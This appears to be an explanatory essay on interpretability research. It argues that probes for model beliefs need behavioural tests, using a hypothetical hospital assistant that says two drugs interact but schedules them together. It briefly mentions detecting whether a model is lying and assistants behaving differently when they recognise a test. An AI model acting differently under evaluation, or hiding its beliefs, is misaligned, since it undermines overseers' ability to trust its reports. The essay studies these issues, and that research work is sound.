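*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that researchers can't identify beliefs from activations unless they also study behaviour in varied settings. One reason is that a probe's results depend on the categories researchers choose. In work on the Othello-playing model, classifying the squares as black or white gave very different results from classifying them relative to the player whose turn it was. Researchers who use a label such as "true" might likewise miss a better one, such as "what experts believe".

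The paper's main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it for a purpose, which is also the difference between the two hospital assistants. Accepted claims can guide output, fit together and cover many subjects, so acceptance may meet much the same criteria as belief. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the situation. Belief should respond to evidence but not to practical stakes alone, whereas acceptance may respond to the stakes. Current probes seem too coarse to detect this difference. Fragmented beliefs raise the same difficulty, because one has to observe someone in several contexts to learn which fragment guides them in each.

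An example from biology supports the argument. Some fish sense their surroundings with weak electric fields, and scientists studied how the fish's brains respond by applying signals to the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that prey produce much more localised signals. Testing with localised signals revealed a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

The paper also cites an experiment by Geng and colleagues that involved no internal measurements. They asked models, for example, whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and separately had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had read or argued about the subject, both their opinions and their choices shifted. This result can be used to predict what models will do without deciding whether they have beliefs, but someone who wants to know whether a model is lying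 still has reason to ask what it believes.

The objection is strongest against a probe tested only on lists of true and false sentences. It is weaker against the swaps, because Gurnee and colleagues made the same internal change in several tasks and recorded what the model then did. But those tasks were short prompts, with nothing at stake and no tools to use.

Researchers could also use behaviour to work out which internal states to look for. To tell whether each of the hospital's assistants believes that two medicines interact or only accepts it, a tester could start with other models whose behaviour already shows the difference. Models that only accept it would stop keeping the medicines apart when told that a safety rule no longer applied, while models that believe it would stop only when shown evidence that the medicines don't interact. If a probe trained on these models correctly classified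 new models on different medicines, the tester would have some reason to trust its classification of the hospital's assistants.

### When words and actions conflict

Suppose an assistant says drugs A and B interact but schedules them together for most patients. It may fail to retrieve the interaction while it writes a schedule. It may retrieve the interaction but not use it, as Claude did with "Spanish" when it continued the passage. Or it may use it but give more weight to another goal, such as keeping all the doses at mealtimes.

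The tester could look for the state that produces the assistant's answer by finding a change to the activations that makes it say the medicines don't interact. She could then check for that state while the assistant writes schedules, and make the same change. If the state is missing, the assistant probably isn't retrieving the fact. If the state is present but changing it doesn't affect the schedules, the assistant isn't using it. In either case, she should say only that the assistant has a belief it can use when someone asks about the interaction. If the change makes the assistant put the medicines together even more often, the state was already influencing its schedules, and she can attribute the belief without that restriction.

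Giving the assistant a reminder often takes less work than examining its internal states. Examining them therefore helps most when a reminder would change what a researcher wants to measure, or when the assistant behaves differently because it recognises a test.

The internal test needs controls too. She should try it on a pair of medicines whose interaction the assistant reliably takes into account, and on a pair it has no information about. If the method finds no relevant state even for the first pair, she can't conclude anything from its failure to find one for A and B. That could easily happen with the basic Jacobian lens, which can identify only concepts that the model writes as a single token, because many medicine names are longer than one token.
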